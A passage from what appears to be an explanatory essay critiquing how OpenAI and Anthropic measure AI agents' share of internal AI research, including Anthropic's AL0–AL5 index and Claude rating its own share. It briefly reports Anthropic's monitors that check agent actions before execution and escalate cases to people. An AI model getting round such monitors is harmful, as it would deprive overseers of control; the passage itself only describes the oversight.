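The figure is the share of successful tasks in which the classifier found that somebody stepped in one or more times. People often read it as the share that still needed help, but some interventions may have been unnecessary, and some sessions without one may have succeeded by luck. The figure doesn't show how often people stepped in and the task failed anyway. It also doesn't show how long they spent, so a one-sentence correction counts the same as an afternoon of help.

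The sample also leaves out the hardest cases. OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain and could judge success only where the records showed what had happened. Records show whether a script ran, but they usually don't show whether an experiment was worth running, at least not for months. The success rates therefore measure engineering better than judgement. OpenAI's researchers seem to delegate engineering more than judgement, since high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what their agents write.

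OpenAI also reports that its agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. An agent that took twice as long over the same task would raise this number. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude leads, using an index based on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL3 means that the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February.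 More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Any percentage of work done by agents depends on what counts as one task. Epoch AI says standard job descriptions are too vague to settle this, with entries such as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

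Claude therefore rated Claude's share of the work. Using a separate model as the judge prevents the first one from grading its own report, but two versions of Claude may share blind spots. Asking employees is not clearly better. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. People who don't know Claude's ratings could instead rate a random sample of the same tasks, using the original records.

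The index can also change suddenly because the scale has discrete steps. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, so at least 64% is at AL3. A modest improvement in the agent, or a slightly looser reading of "close human direction", could move much of that work to AL4 at once. The change since the start of the year is still too large to dismiss, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* puts the AL4 share at 1% as late as March.

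An AL4 rating requires a supervisor but doesn't specify how closely that person must check the work. Anthropic has published figures on oversight, but they cover dangerous behaviour, not research mistakes such as a badly chosen dataset. Its monitors check every action before an agent carries it out. They blocked about one in 47,000 actions in August, and they pass roughly 50 cases a week to people.

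Even with perfect ratings, the index would not show whether Anthropic's researchers were right to delegate. In the invented project, the split plan hands over 80% of the work, measured by the days it takes by hand, and delegating everything hands over 100%. Delegating everything takes twice as many of the researcher's days per sound study, but it would be the better choice if the agent's designs were sound more than 40% of the time. The shares would be the same either way. They also depend on the unit of measurement. If design and engineering each counted as one task, the split plan's share would be 50%.

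Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic uses "leads" to mean completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.8 arguably led both projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave it, from the literature search to the finished paper, but the original authors rejected both.
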